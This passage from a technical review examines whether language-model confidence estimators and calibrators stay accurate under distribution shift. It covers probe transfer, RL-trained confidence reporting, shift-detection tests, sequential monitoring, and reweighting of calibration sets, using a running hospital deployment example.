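The figure for writing style is probably too low because Mishra and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best layer for each style. Other ways of choosing the layer gave average falls of 0.08 to 0.16, so writing style may matter as much as the move to MMLU-medical. The fall on MedMCQA is larger than either.

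Question format does not explain the result on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of MedQA left the AUROC at 0.56. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not test it. If they are right, the probe had partly learned to recognise one exam's style of wrong answer. The errors a model makes in its own free text could differ from the wrong answers in either exam.

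The probes were also badly calibrated. Mishra and colleagues fitted calibrators on half of the held-out MedQA statements (about 100) and tested them on the other half. Averaged over all models and writing styles, the ECE was 0.341 for the raw probe, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, which probably overfitted such a small sample. These figures are all from MedQA, so they don't show how well the calibrators would work on another exam.

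Thresholds were less stable than ranking. For one model, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A hospital that set its cutoff on textbook questions could accept or reject almost every statement when staff typed in clinical notes, even if the AUROC fell only moderately.

### Models trained to report confidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their question-only classifier partly generalised to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them.

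Later methods differ in what they train the estimator to predict. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish whether one answer is correct from the share of sampled answers to the same question that are correct. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, 0.6 is the ideal estimate of that share, but it still has a Brier score of 0.24 against the individual answers, which is the variance of the labels (0.6 × 0.4).

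Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state both quantities, one before it starts reasoning and the other after it has answered. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A stated confidence p earns

$$R=1-(p-t)^2.$$

For a confidence estimate made before reasoning, the target t is the share of the model's solutions that are correct. For an estimate made after the answer, t is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has probability r of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals r, so exaggerating confidence does not increase it.

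Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained only on mathematics problems. The table compares the confidence they state after the answer with that of the same models before training.

| Test set | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
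| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved in every case, but the 7B model's ranking did not improve on GPQA. Its Brier score there was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have received by stating its average accuracy for every question. On SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time and remained heavily overconfident.

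The targets mattered more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two statements, the 7B model's ECE barely changed on mathematics (from 0.028 to 0.024) but rose from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA.

One comparison method trained the 30B model to state its confidence only before answering. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, almost the best of any method, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. The ECE was 0.190 on GPQA (61% accuracy), 0.183 on TriviaQA (62%) and 0.756 on SimpleQA (5%). All four results are consistent with a model that states about 80% confidence for every question. That is close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics, so the ECE revealed the problem only when accuracy changed.

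*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, which trains a small separate network on a language model's hidden states without changing the model's own training. The network learns from solutions that the model writes during reinforcement learning on mathematics, including many errors from early in training. Its target is either the answer's correctness or, in a second version, the question's success rate for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

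For Qwen3-8B, the version trained on individual labels was much worse at ranking answers on factual questions than on mathematics, with average AUROC falling from 0.896 on five mathematics sets to 0.726 on five factual sets. The version trained on success rates had nearly the same average calibration error (ECE) on both, 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on factual questions, although accuracy fell from 64% to 31%.

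The stable ECE may be partly luck. On a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the success-rate targets average 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so this version tends to understate confidence. That reduces accuracy somewhat on mathematics but can offset overconfidence on harder questions. Still, with the same targets, a network of the same design that learned only from the finished model's answers did much worse than CoCal, with an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions. Ni and colleagues think the early errors may explain the difference.

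Another method, CALM, changes the probabilities from which a model samples its answers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model on correct answers while adjusting a scale and a shift for every token in its vocabulary, so that its predictions become less concentrated on held-out inputs, which need no labels. They trained CALM on PopQA and tested it on TriviaQA with Sem-ECE, the measure based on agreement in meaning between sampled answers.

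Average calibration error across four models fell from 0.085 before training to 0.067 after. Nearly all of the improvement came from Vicuna-7B (0.142 to 0.111) and Mistral-7B (0.074 to 0.037). The shift between datasets was also mild, since both contain short factual questions. Jin and colleagues measured only calibration error and accuracy, so the effect on ranking is unknown.

### Why the findings disagree

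The table sets some of the discouraging results beside the encouraging ones. Each pair of numbers compares the training domain with the new one.

| Estimator | Move | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2-7B (Cho and colleagues) | TruthfulQA to three other datasets | 0.90 → 0.66 | – |
| Medical probe, four models (Mishra and colleagues) | MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.78 → 0.57 | – |
| CoCal, individual labels (Ni and colleagues) | Mathematics to factual questions | 0.90 → 0.73 | – |
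| CoCal, success rates (Ni and colleagues) | Mathematics to factual questions | – | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| CALIBER, 30B (Finlay and colleagues) | Mathematics to TriviaQA | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.02 → 0.11 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The worst results are for ranking, and most of the encouraging ones are for calibration. CALIBER's ranking was better on TriviaQA than on mathematics, but its calibration was worse. AUROC also depends on how easy a dataset's errors are to spot, so the higher AUROC on TriviaQA doesn't mean the estimator itself improved.

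The probe studies could also have missed a large part of the calibration problem. Cho, Bhandari, Mishra and their colleagues used test sets with equal or similar numbers of correct and incorrect answers, or reported only how well the probe ranked the answers. A probe that still ranked answers well in a new domain could be far too confident if accuracy there were much lower.

The size of the shift explains some of the remaining difference. The medical probe lost little on new specialties, and CALM moved between two similar sets of questions. But a shift's size is hard to judge from its description. The CALIBER and CoCal studies both moved from mathematics to factual questions, yet they reported very different results for RLCR, a method that rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches the correctness of its answer. In Finlay and colleagues' 7B test, RLCR had an ECE of 0.161 and an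 AUROC of 0.814 on TriviaQA. On Ni and colleagues' five factual sets, it had an ECE of 0.354 and an AUROC of 0.666. The two tests used different models, and Ni and colleagues' questions were much harder. In their test, accuracy fell from 54% on mathematics to 31% on the factual sets, while average stated confidence rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

Correctness labels also explain part of the difference in results, especially for long answers. The encouraging results come mainly from numerical answers, multiple-choice letters and short facts, which are comparatively easy to grade. The long answers in Stacey and colleagues' study are the closest to everyday use of a language model, and the measured ranking for these answers depended heavily on the grader. For such answers, the evidence does not yet show whether a probe has failed to transfer or has learned a different grader's standard.

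## Detecting that a calibrator no longer fits

Some weeks after launch, the hospital wants to know whether answers given 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time. By then it has thousands of deployment prompts, answers and scores, but few or no labels. It can easily test whether the prompts or scores have changed, but the calibrator may still be accurate after such a change. Testing the calibrator directly requires someone to grade answers.

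### Comparing the prompts

Software usually compares calibration prompts with deployment prompts by first converting each prompt into an embedding, a vector of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. A two-sample test then checks whether the two sets of embeddings differ by more than chance would explain.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a test that trains a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from deployment prompts. The operator splits each set in half, trains the classifier on the first halves, and tests it on the second halves. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. An accuracy of 60% on 200 held-out prompts, 100 from each set, is 2.8 standard errors above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The classifier also yields an estimate of the density ratio, which the next section uses.

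Kernel two-sample tests need no training. A kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is exp(−‖x−y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within the collections with similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2\,E[k(x,y)].$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the calibration prompts, and y and y′ are independent draws from the deployment prompts. If the two distributions are equal, the three terms cancel. To judge whether an observed value is large, the software shuffles prompts between the two sets many times, recomputes the value after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

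*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a newer test, which counts how many examples from one collection have their nearest neighbour in that same collection. The test was competitive with kernel tests at detecting machine-written text and hallucinations.

These tests need a fair amount of data. On simulated shifts in two image collections, Rabanser and colleagues' classifier test detected 21% of shifts with 100 deployment examples and 67% with 10,000. The best kernel test detected 43% with 100 examples.

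### Why a detected shift may be harmless

Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that were easy to detect but harmless. In one collection of object photographs, the training data had angles up to 175° and the test data had angles from 180°. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the image classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the sixes lean slightly differently between the two sets.

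With enough data, a two-sample test will detect almost any difference between P(X) and Q(X), but the calibrator becomes wrong only if, among inputs with the same score, the density ratio is correlated with the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose the hospital opens a second site whose staff write "paracetamol" where the first site's staff write "acetaminophen". A classifier could easily separate the two sites' prompts, but the calibrator would still fit if the model's answers to both had the same scores and were equally reliable.

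Afrin and Shihab tested how well calibration transfers between eight domains. A classifier using word counts separated questions in the calibration domain from those in the new domain with a median AUROC of 1.0. An alarm based on this classifier would have gone off for most transfers, but transferred Platt scaling worsened the Brier score in only about a third of them.

The measured size of a shift is not a reliable guide either. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of real prompts to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned models on prompts and responses from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. A judge compared each model's responses with those of another model trained on data similar to the test prompts. The table gives averages over three base models. MAUVE,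 a similarity measure based on embeddings, averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same data.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the models lost about twice as often across groups as across periods. Part of this gap probably comes from the study's design, because the rivals in the time test had also trained on the earlier months and so resembled the models they competed with. The study measured response quality, which can fall without harming calibration if confidence falls with it.

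*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) bounds the increase in the error rate for a conformal threshold set at a fixed level. The bound is a constant times the average distance between the new prompt's embedding and those of the calibration prompts. The constant reflects how quickly the distribution of risk can change as embeddings move apart. Its value is unknown in practice, so the paper doesn't treat the bound as a guarantee.

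Tests on prompts also miss some harmful changes. If the operator lowers the sampling temperature or updates the model, the prompts stay the same while the answers and scores change. Embedding each prompt together with its answer would reveal some of these changes.

### Comparing the scores

Of the methods that Rabanser and colleagues tried, the best overall compared the image classifier's output probabilities instead of the images. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 deployment examples and 79% with 10,000. For each class, it applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

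$$D=\max_s\big|F_P(s)-F_Q(s)\big|,$$

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. A calibrator with a single confidence score needs only one such test. With 200 scores from each period, a gap above about 0.136 is significant at the 5% level. If 30% of the old scores and 50% of the new ones are at or below 0.8, the gap is at least 0.2 and the test raises an alarm.

This is a good way to catch a software change. In Kim and Kang's experiments, for example, changing the prompt shifted the token scores of the same answers so much that a small sample would be enough to detect the shift.

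But the score distribution can stay the same while the calibrator becomes wrong. In the example with easy and hard questions, both kinds had the same mix of scores, so the score distribution did not change when every reported probability became 20 points too high. Ma and colleagues' results with Llama are close to this case, since average confidence barely changed between the two arithmetic sets while accuracy fell sharply.

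The reverse also happens, as in the earlier case of new staff who ask more low-scoring questions. When Afrin and Shihab adjusted for other predictors, the distance between the old and new score distributions was not clearly related to the Brier score after calibration.

A related approach estimates accuracy from the scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold so that the share of labelled examples scoring below it equals their error rate. The share of new examples below that threshold is the predicted error rate. If 30% of calibration answers are wrong and 30% score below 0.72, the threshold is 0.72. If 45% of deployment answers score below 0.72, predicted accuracy is 55%. To check the calibrator, an operator could compare this estimate with the average reported probability.

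On various image and text classifiers, this method estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier ones. But it still depends on the relation between score and correctness staying the same. In the example with easy and hard questions, any estimate based only on the scores would stay at the original 55% while true accuracy fell to 35%. Agreement between answers is no more reliable, since it can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026).

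### Monitoring a stream

Deployment data arrive continuously, and an operator who repeats an ordinary test will eventually get a false alarm. If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a test for changes in a language-model judge, when repeated after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

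A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of bets. Each new example gets a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest earlier example. Its p-value is the share of examples so far, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

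An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against this even spread. Before each p-value appears, the gambler sets ε to −1, 0 or 1, and the p-value then multiplies the money by

$$h(p)=1+\varepsilon\,(p-0.5).$$

With evenly spread p-values, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. If new examples are strange enough to keep producing p-values of 0.1, a gambler who always sets ε to −1 gains 40% each time and passes 100 after 14 examples.

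Prinster and colleagues run two of these martingales. One uses only inputs, so it detects changes in Q(X). The other also uses labels and adjusts for covariate shift by weighting the old data. If only the labelled one raises an alarm, the likely cause is conditional shift. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe for the adjustment. On medical-spending data with a harmless shift, the weighted martingale raised no alarm, but a standard one did, even though conformal coverage had stayed above its target.

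On three datasets with harmful conditional shifts, the martingales raised an alarm after an average of 115 to 192 examples, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracked errors directly. These experiments used ordinary predictive models and a label for every example. Without labels, a hospital could run only the input martingale, or a similar one on confidence scores, and could not tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

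The false-alarm guarantee also fails if the stream is not exchangeable to begin with. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) monitored systems that corrected time-series forecasts. With a 5% limit on false alarms, about 7 of their 135 runs on unaltered real data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial data, so a coding error does not explain the result. Forecasting data depend unusually strongly on their own past, and some of the real streams may have contained drift. But questions to a hospital's model are also related to one another, since the same person asks follow-ups and topics differ at night and at weekends. An operator can measure how much this matters by running the monitor on data from a past period when the calibrator is known to have worked.

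*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to ignore harmless shifts by using estimated errors in place of the unavailable true errors and adjusting the alarm threshold to control false alarms. The method performed well under several kinds of shift. However, estimates based on labelled data must remain valid in deployment, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that they do.

### The limit of unlabelled data

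Afrin and Shihab prove this limit with two possible worlds. Suppose that every deployment answer has the same recorded input and the same score. In world A, such an answer has a 1/4 chance of being correct, and in world B it has a 3/4 chance. The unlabelled data are identical in both, and so are the old labelled data, so any procedure must report the same probability q in both worlds. Its errors then satisfy

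$$\big|q-\tfrac14\big|+\big|q-\tfrac34\big|\ge\tfrac12,$$

which means that at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Reporting 0.5 gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds, and no procedure can guarantee less. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because the two worlds produce the same data in any quantity.

Assuming covariate shift means assuming that answers to a given input are as likely to be correct in deployment as in calibration. If the input occurs in the calibration set and about 75% of its labelled answers were correct, the chance in deployment must also be about 75%, which rules out one of the two worlds. If the input never occurs in the calibration set, both worlds remain possible.

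Garg and colleagues prove a more general version for classifiers. Without further assumptions about the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the assumptions about the shift determine Q(Y|X) uniquely. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift does this, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

The same unlabelled data can fit covariate shift and label shift equally well, even though the two assumptions imply different accuracies. Suppose half of the calibration answers are short, and that 80% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones are correct. In deployment, only 40% of answers are short. Under covariate shift, accuracy at each length stays the same, so overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%. Under label shift, the share of short answers stays at two thirds among correct answers and one quarter among wrong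 ones. Accuracy must then be 36% for 40% of all answers to be short, since 0.36 × 2/3 + 0.64 × 1/4 = 0.4.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, reach the same conclusion for conformal methods. Their bound on the deployment error includes a term for conditional shift, which they note cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. A monitor that uses only unlabelled data may therefore raise no alarm even when the calibrator has stopped working.

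### What an accuracy gap shows

With labels, the simplest quantity to measure is accuracy. Let π be the accuracy in deployment and μ the average probability that the calibrator reports there. The calibration error is the average gap at each reported probability,

$$\text{CE}=E_Q\Big[\big|E_Q[Y\mid g(S)]-g(S)\big|\Big].$$

An average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so

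$$\text{CE}\ge\Big|E_Q\big[E_Q[Y\mid g(S)]-g(S)\big]\Big|=|\pi-\mu|.$$

In the example with easy and hard questions, accuracy in deployment is 35%, but the average reported probability is still 55%. The calibration error is therefore at least 20 points. It is exactly 20 here because the reported probability is too high at both scores, so the errors don't cancel out in the average.

The bound compares accuracy with the reported probabilities, not with accuracy on the calibration set, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show that the calibrator is wrong.

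Unchanged accuracy does not show that the calibrator still works. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which the calibrator reports a confidence of 1/4 for half of the answers and 3/4 for the other half, and both values match the actual accuracy on the calibration set. In one deployment nothing changes, while in another, answers reported at 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time and answers reported at 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. Overall accuracy is 50% on the calibration set and in both deployments, but the calibration error is 0 in the first deployment and 1/2 in the second.

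In their experiments, the accuracy gap, estimated from 16 labelled answers in each new domain, only weakly predicted how much harm Platt scaling did. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. The only predictor that worked for both models' answers was the Brier score of the raw confidence on the same 16 answers, which also requires labels.

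Afrin and Shihab also turn the bound into a certificate that a calibrator has failed. It starts with the measured accuracy gap and subtracts the change in the average reported probability, any mismatch between average probability and accuracy on the calibration set, and an allowance for sampling error. If the result exceeds a chosen tolerance, the calibrator fails. With n labels from each setting, K candidate calibrators and an error probability of δ, the allowance is 6ε, where

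$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(4(K+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

For six calibrators and 95% confidence, 1,024 labels from each setting give an ε of 0.056 and an allowance of 0.33. With a tolerance of 0.10, the measured accuracy has to change by more than 43 percentage points for the certificate to reject a calibrator, even if nothing else is subtracted. In simulations based on real judge records, the certificate rejected only 12.8% of the calibrators that truly exceeded the tolerance, and none with 256 labels or fewer. A failure to reject a calibrator is not evidence that it is good. Afrin and Shihab found that refitting the calibrator with 16 labels helped more.

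### Fifty labels at one confidence level

A much cheaper check looks at a single reported probability. Suppose the hospital picks 50 deployment answers at random from those reported at 0.8, and a pharmacist grades them. If the calibrator is right, about 40 should be correct, and the standard error of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}=0.057.$$

If only 30 are correct, the share is 60%, 3.5 standard errors too low. A calibrator that was right at this level would produce a result this poor less than once in a thousand samples. The 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 46% to 74%. In the earlier example, showing an answer cost less than checking it only when accuracy was above 75%. The whole interval is below that threshold, so at those costs the hospital should send these answers to a pharmacist.

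This check needs far fewer labels than the certificate because it tests one calibrator at one level that the hospital chose in advance. The certificate also has to allow for sampling error in the old data, and its formula assumes the data vary as much as they possibly could.

A check of 50 labeled answers can easily miss a smaller error. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when 34 or fewer of the 50 are correct, which gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true accuracy is 70% rather than the reported 80%, the check will detect the error only about 43% of the time. It also doesn't measure accuracy for answers reported at 0.6 or 0.95, and testing many confidence levels raises the chance of a false alarm.

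Errors can also cancel within a level. The calibrator in the example with easy and hard questions would pass this check before the mix changed, although its confidence was already too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. Li found a similar problem when monitoring a drop in quality that affected only one topic. A single monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic could detect one.

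The sample must also be random. Answers that users complain about are more often wrong, so 50 of them could make a good calibrator look bad. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that a classifier most confidently identifies as deployment data. This is a good way to find a harmful shift, but those examples don't represent all deployment answers.

Grading errors can produce a false alarm of exactly this size, as with the grader in the earlier example that rejected a quarter of the correct answers. A pharmacist may grade more reliably than a language-model judge, but the calibration answers should be graded by the same standard.

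To repeat the check over time, the hospital needs a test designed for repeated use. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies the betting approach to calibration itself, using each prediction and its outcome. Its monitor raises an alarm when the relation between predictions and outcomes changes, so a monitor started at launch would miss a calibrator that was wrong from the first day and stayed wrong in the same way. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs fewer true labels because it combines a few of them with many machine-generated ones, while still controlling false alarms.

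If a language model acts as the judge that labels answers, an update to that model can look like a fault in the calibrator. Li addresses this by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Changes in users' questions cannot affect these scores, so a drift in them indicates that the judge has changed. In tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

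## Reweighting the calibration set to resemble deployment

Suppose the hospital assumes covariate shift, meaning that staff now ask a different mix of questions but the model is as likely as before to answer any given question correctly. The hospital can then correct the calibrator without new labels. It estimates how much the frequency of each kind of question has changed, then refits the calibrator on the old labeled answers, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common.

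### Why weighting works

Fitting a calibrator g means choosing the function with the lowest average loss ℓ, for example the squared error. The hospital wants the lowest loss in deployment, where it has no labels. That loss can be rewritten as

$$\begin{aligned}E_Q[\ell(g(S),Y)]&=\sum_x Q(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(S(x)),y)\\&=\sum_x w(x)P(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(S(x)),y)\\&=E_P[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)].\end{aligned}$$

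The second line replaces Q(y|x) with P(y|x), which assumes covariate shift, and Q(x) with w(x)P(x), which requires overlap. As before, the score must be a fixed function of X.

The last line needs labels only from the calibration set. Afrin and Shihab note that the identity holds for any calibrator and any loss. So with exact weights and enough data, weighted Platt scaling finds the best Platt curve for deployment, though even that curve may fit poorly.

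In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose 400 calibration answers have a score of 0.8. Of these, 300 are easy (270 correct) and 100 are hard (50 correct). With weights of 1/3 for easy answers and 3 for hard ones, the correct answers have a total weight of 240 out of 400, which gives the true deployment accuracy of 60%.

### Estimating the weights

In practice, the hospital has to estimate the density ratios from the prompts:

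1. Embed the calibration prompts and a sample of deployment prompts.
2. Train a classifier to output c(x), the probability that a prompt comes from deployment.
3. Convert the output for each calibration prompt into a weight,

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

where ρ is the share of deployment prompts in the classifier's training data.

4. Cap (clip) the largest weights and rescale them all to average 1.
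5. Refit the calibrator, multiplying each answer's loss by its weight.

The third step follows from Bayes' rule. If the two sets of prompts are equally large, the ideal classifier outputs Q(x)/(P(x)+Q(x)), and dividing this output by one minus the output gives Q(x)/P(x). In the example, the classifier would output 0.25 for easy questions and 0.75 for hard ones, which gives weights of 1/3 and 3.

Small errors in the classifier matter most when its output is close to 1, because an output of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and 0.99 gives 99. The classifier must therefore be well calibrated itself, and Park and colleagues apply temperature scaling to theirs. It also should not be trained on the prompts it will weight, because it could memorise them and output almost 0 for every one. Cross-fitting avoids this by training a classifier on one half of the data to weight the other half, then swapping the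 halves.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on a few answers. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of the 400 answers is 400²/(300 × 1/9 + 100 × 9), or about 171. The standard error of the 60% estimate is therefore about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the 400 labelled answers had come from deployment.

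A larger shift reduces the effective sample size far more. If only 1% of calibration questions were hard but three quarters of deployment questions were, the four hard answers among the 400 would each have a weight of 75, and the effective sample size would be about 7.

Pampari and Ermon use a general bound on the variance of the weighted loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, one version of the bound is

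$$\text{Var}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell\big]\le\sum_x\frac{Q(x)^2}{P(x)}-\big(E_Q[\ell]\big)^2.$$

The sum measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is 2.33 in the original example, which is also the factor by which the 400 answers shrink to 171.

An effective sample size for the whole calibration set can be misleading, because a decision may depend on only some of the scores. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough. In one family of simulated shifts, the number of labels needed to guarantee a low error rate was almost uncorrelated with the overall effective sample size (rank correlation 0.026), but strongly correlated with a similar measure computed only over the accepted answers (0.936).

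### From Shimodaira to TransCal

The approach goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which weights each example's log-likelihood when fitting a statistical model. Two decades later, several groups applied the idea to calibrators, mostly for image classifiers. They differed mainly in which loss they weighted and how they handled large or inaccurate weights.

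Park and colleagues fit a temperature using a weighted Brier score. They prove that calibration error in deployment is at most the weighted loss plus a penalty for the domain classifier's errors. The penalty includes a factor of (1+U)⁴, where U is the largest possible density ratio. This factor is 256 for U = 3 and 100 million for U = 99, so the bound is of little use when some inputs become much more common in deployment.

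Reweighting the calibration set had mixed results. When a classifier was moved from one collection of handwritten digits (USPS) to another (MNIST), weighting reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 36.9% to 7.7%. When a classifier was moved from MNIST to photographs of house numbers, weighting raised the ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%. The estimated weights varied greatly between ten runs on the same data. Training extra features to make the two sets hard to tell apart reduced the ECE on house numbers to 8.6%.

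Pampari and Ermon weight whichever loss the calibrator normally minimises, such as the log loss for Platt scaling. In an experiment that reversed a 1:4 class ratio, weighting with the known true weights reduced the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.163 to 0.040, almost as low as when they calibrated with labels from the new ratio. When they added enough noise to the true weights, weighted calibration did worse than no calibration.

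With estimated weights, the benefit depended on the calibrator. Pampari and Ermon tested 12 shifts between artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Weighting improved Platt scaling in 11 of them and lowered its average ECE from 0.134 to 0.088. It improved temperature scaling in six and worsened it in six, and the average ECE barely changed (0.096 unweighted, 0.098 weighted). Platt scaling probably gained more because the unweighted version carried over more of the old domain's errors.

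The third method, TransCal, weights the ECE rather than the Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) reduces the effect of extreme weights by raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the easy and hard example, λ = 0.5 turns the weights of 1/3 and 3 into 0.58 and 1.73. The effective sample size rises from 171 to 300, but the estimated accuracy becomes 70%, halfway between the unweighted 80% and the correct 60%.

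TransCal also uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average. True density ratios average 1 on the calibration distribution. If the sampled weights average 1.1 and answers with large weights tend to have large errors, the estimated error is probably too high, so TransCal lowers it.

TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated calibration error. This is a weakness because the λ that gives the lowest estimated error may not give the most accurate estimate. TransCal still did well in tests by Wang, Long and colleagues. On one set of image tasks, its average ECE was 13.5%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary temperature scaling and 19.8% for Park and colleagues' method. Temperature scaling with deployment labels had an average ECE of 6.2%.

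Another test of TransCal used a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. The classifier was trained on reviews from one product category (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances) and applied to another. The average ECE was 16.7% without calibration, 9.2% with ordinary temperature scaling, 5.9% with TransCal and 2.2% with calibration on deployment labels. TransCal beat ordinary temperature scaling in 10 of the 12 category pairs. This is good evidence that weighting can work on language, but reviews of different products share much of their vocabulary, and the classifier had only two possible answers.

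In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) object that these methods need new weights for every shift. They instead corrupt labelled calibration images to varying degrees and calibrate on the version where the model's average confidence is closest to its average in deployment. This avoids density ratios, but it would miss the shift from easy to hard questions, which leaves average confidence unchanged.

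### Why weighting changed nothing between real tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested weighted Platt scaling on language-model judges, starting with artificial shifts whose true weights were known. One was the shift described earlier, in which accuracy falls as confidence rises. The table gives average Brier scores in deployment.

| What changes | Platt scaling | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
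| Mix of scores, strongly (accuracy falls as confidence rises) | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mix of scores, mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Chance of being correct at each score | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Domain (448 real transfers) | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

In the first row, the estimated weights did as well as the true ones, so the method itself works. The third row has a conditional shift, which weighting cannot correct. The artificial shifts in the mix were easy to estimate because they depended only on the score and because each calibration set had 200 examples.

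For the real domains, Afrin and Shihab took the weights from the word-based classifier mentioned earlier. It typically separated the two domains completely, scoring every calibration question as less like deployment than any actual deployment question. The calibration questions got similarly low weights, which rescaling raised to about 1, so the weighted calibrator was almost the same as the unweighted one.

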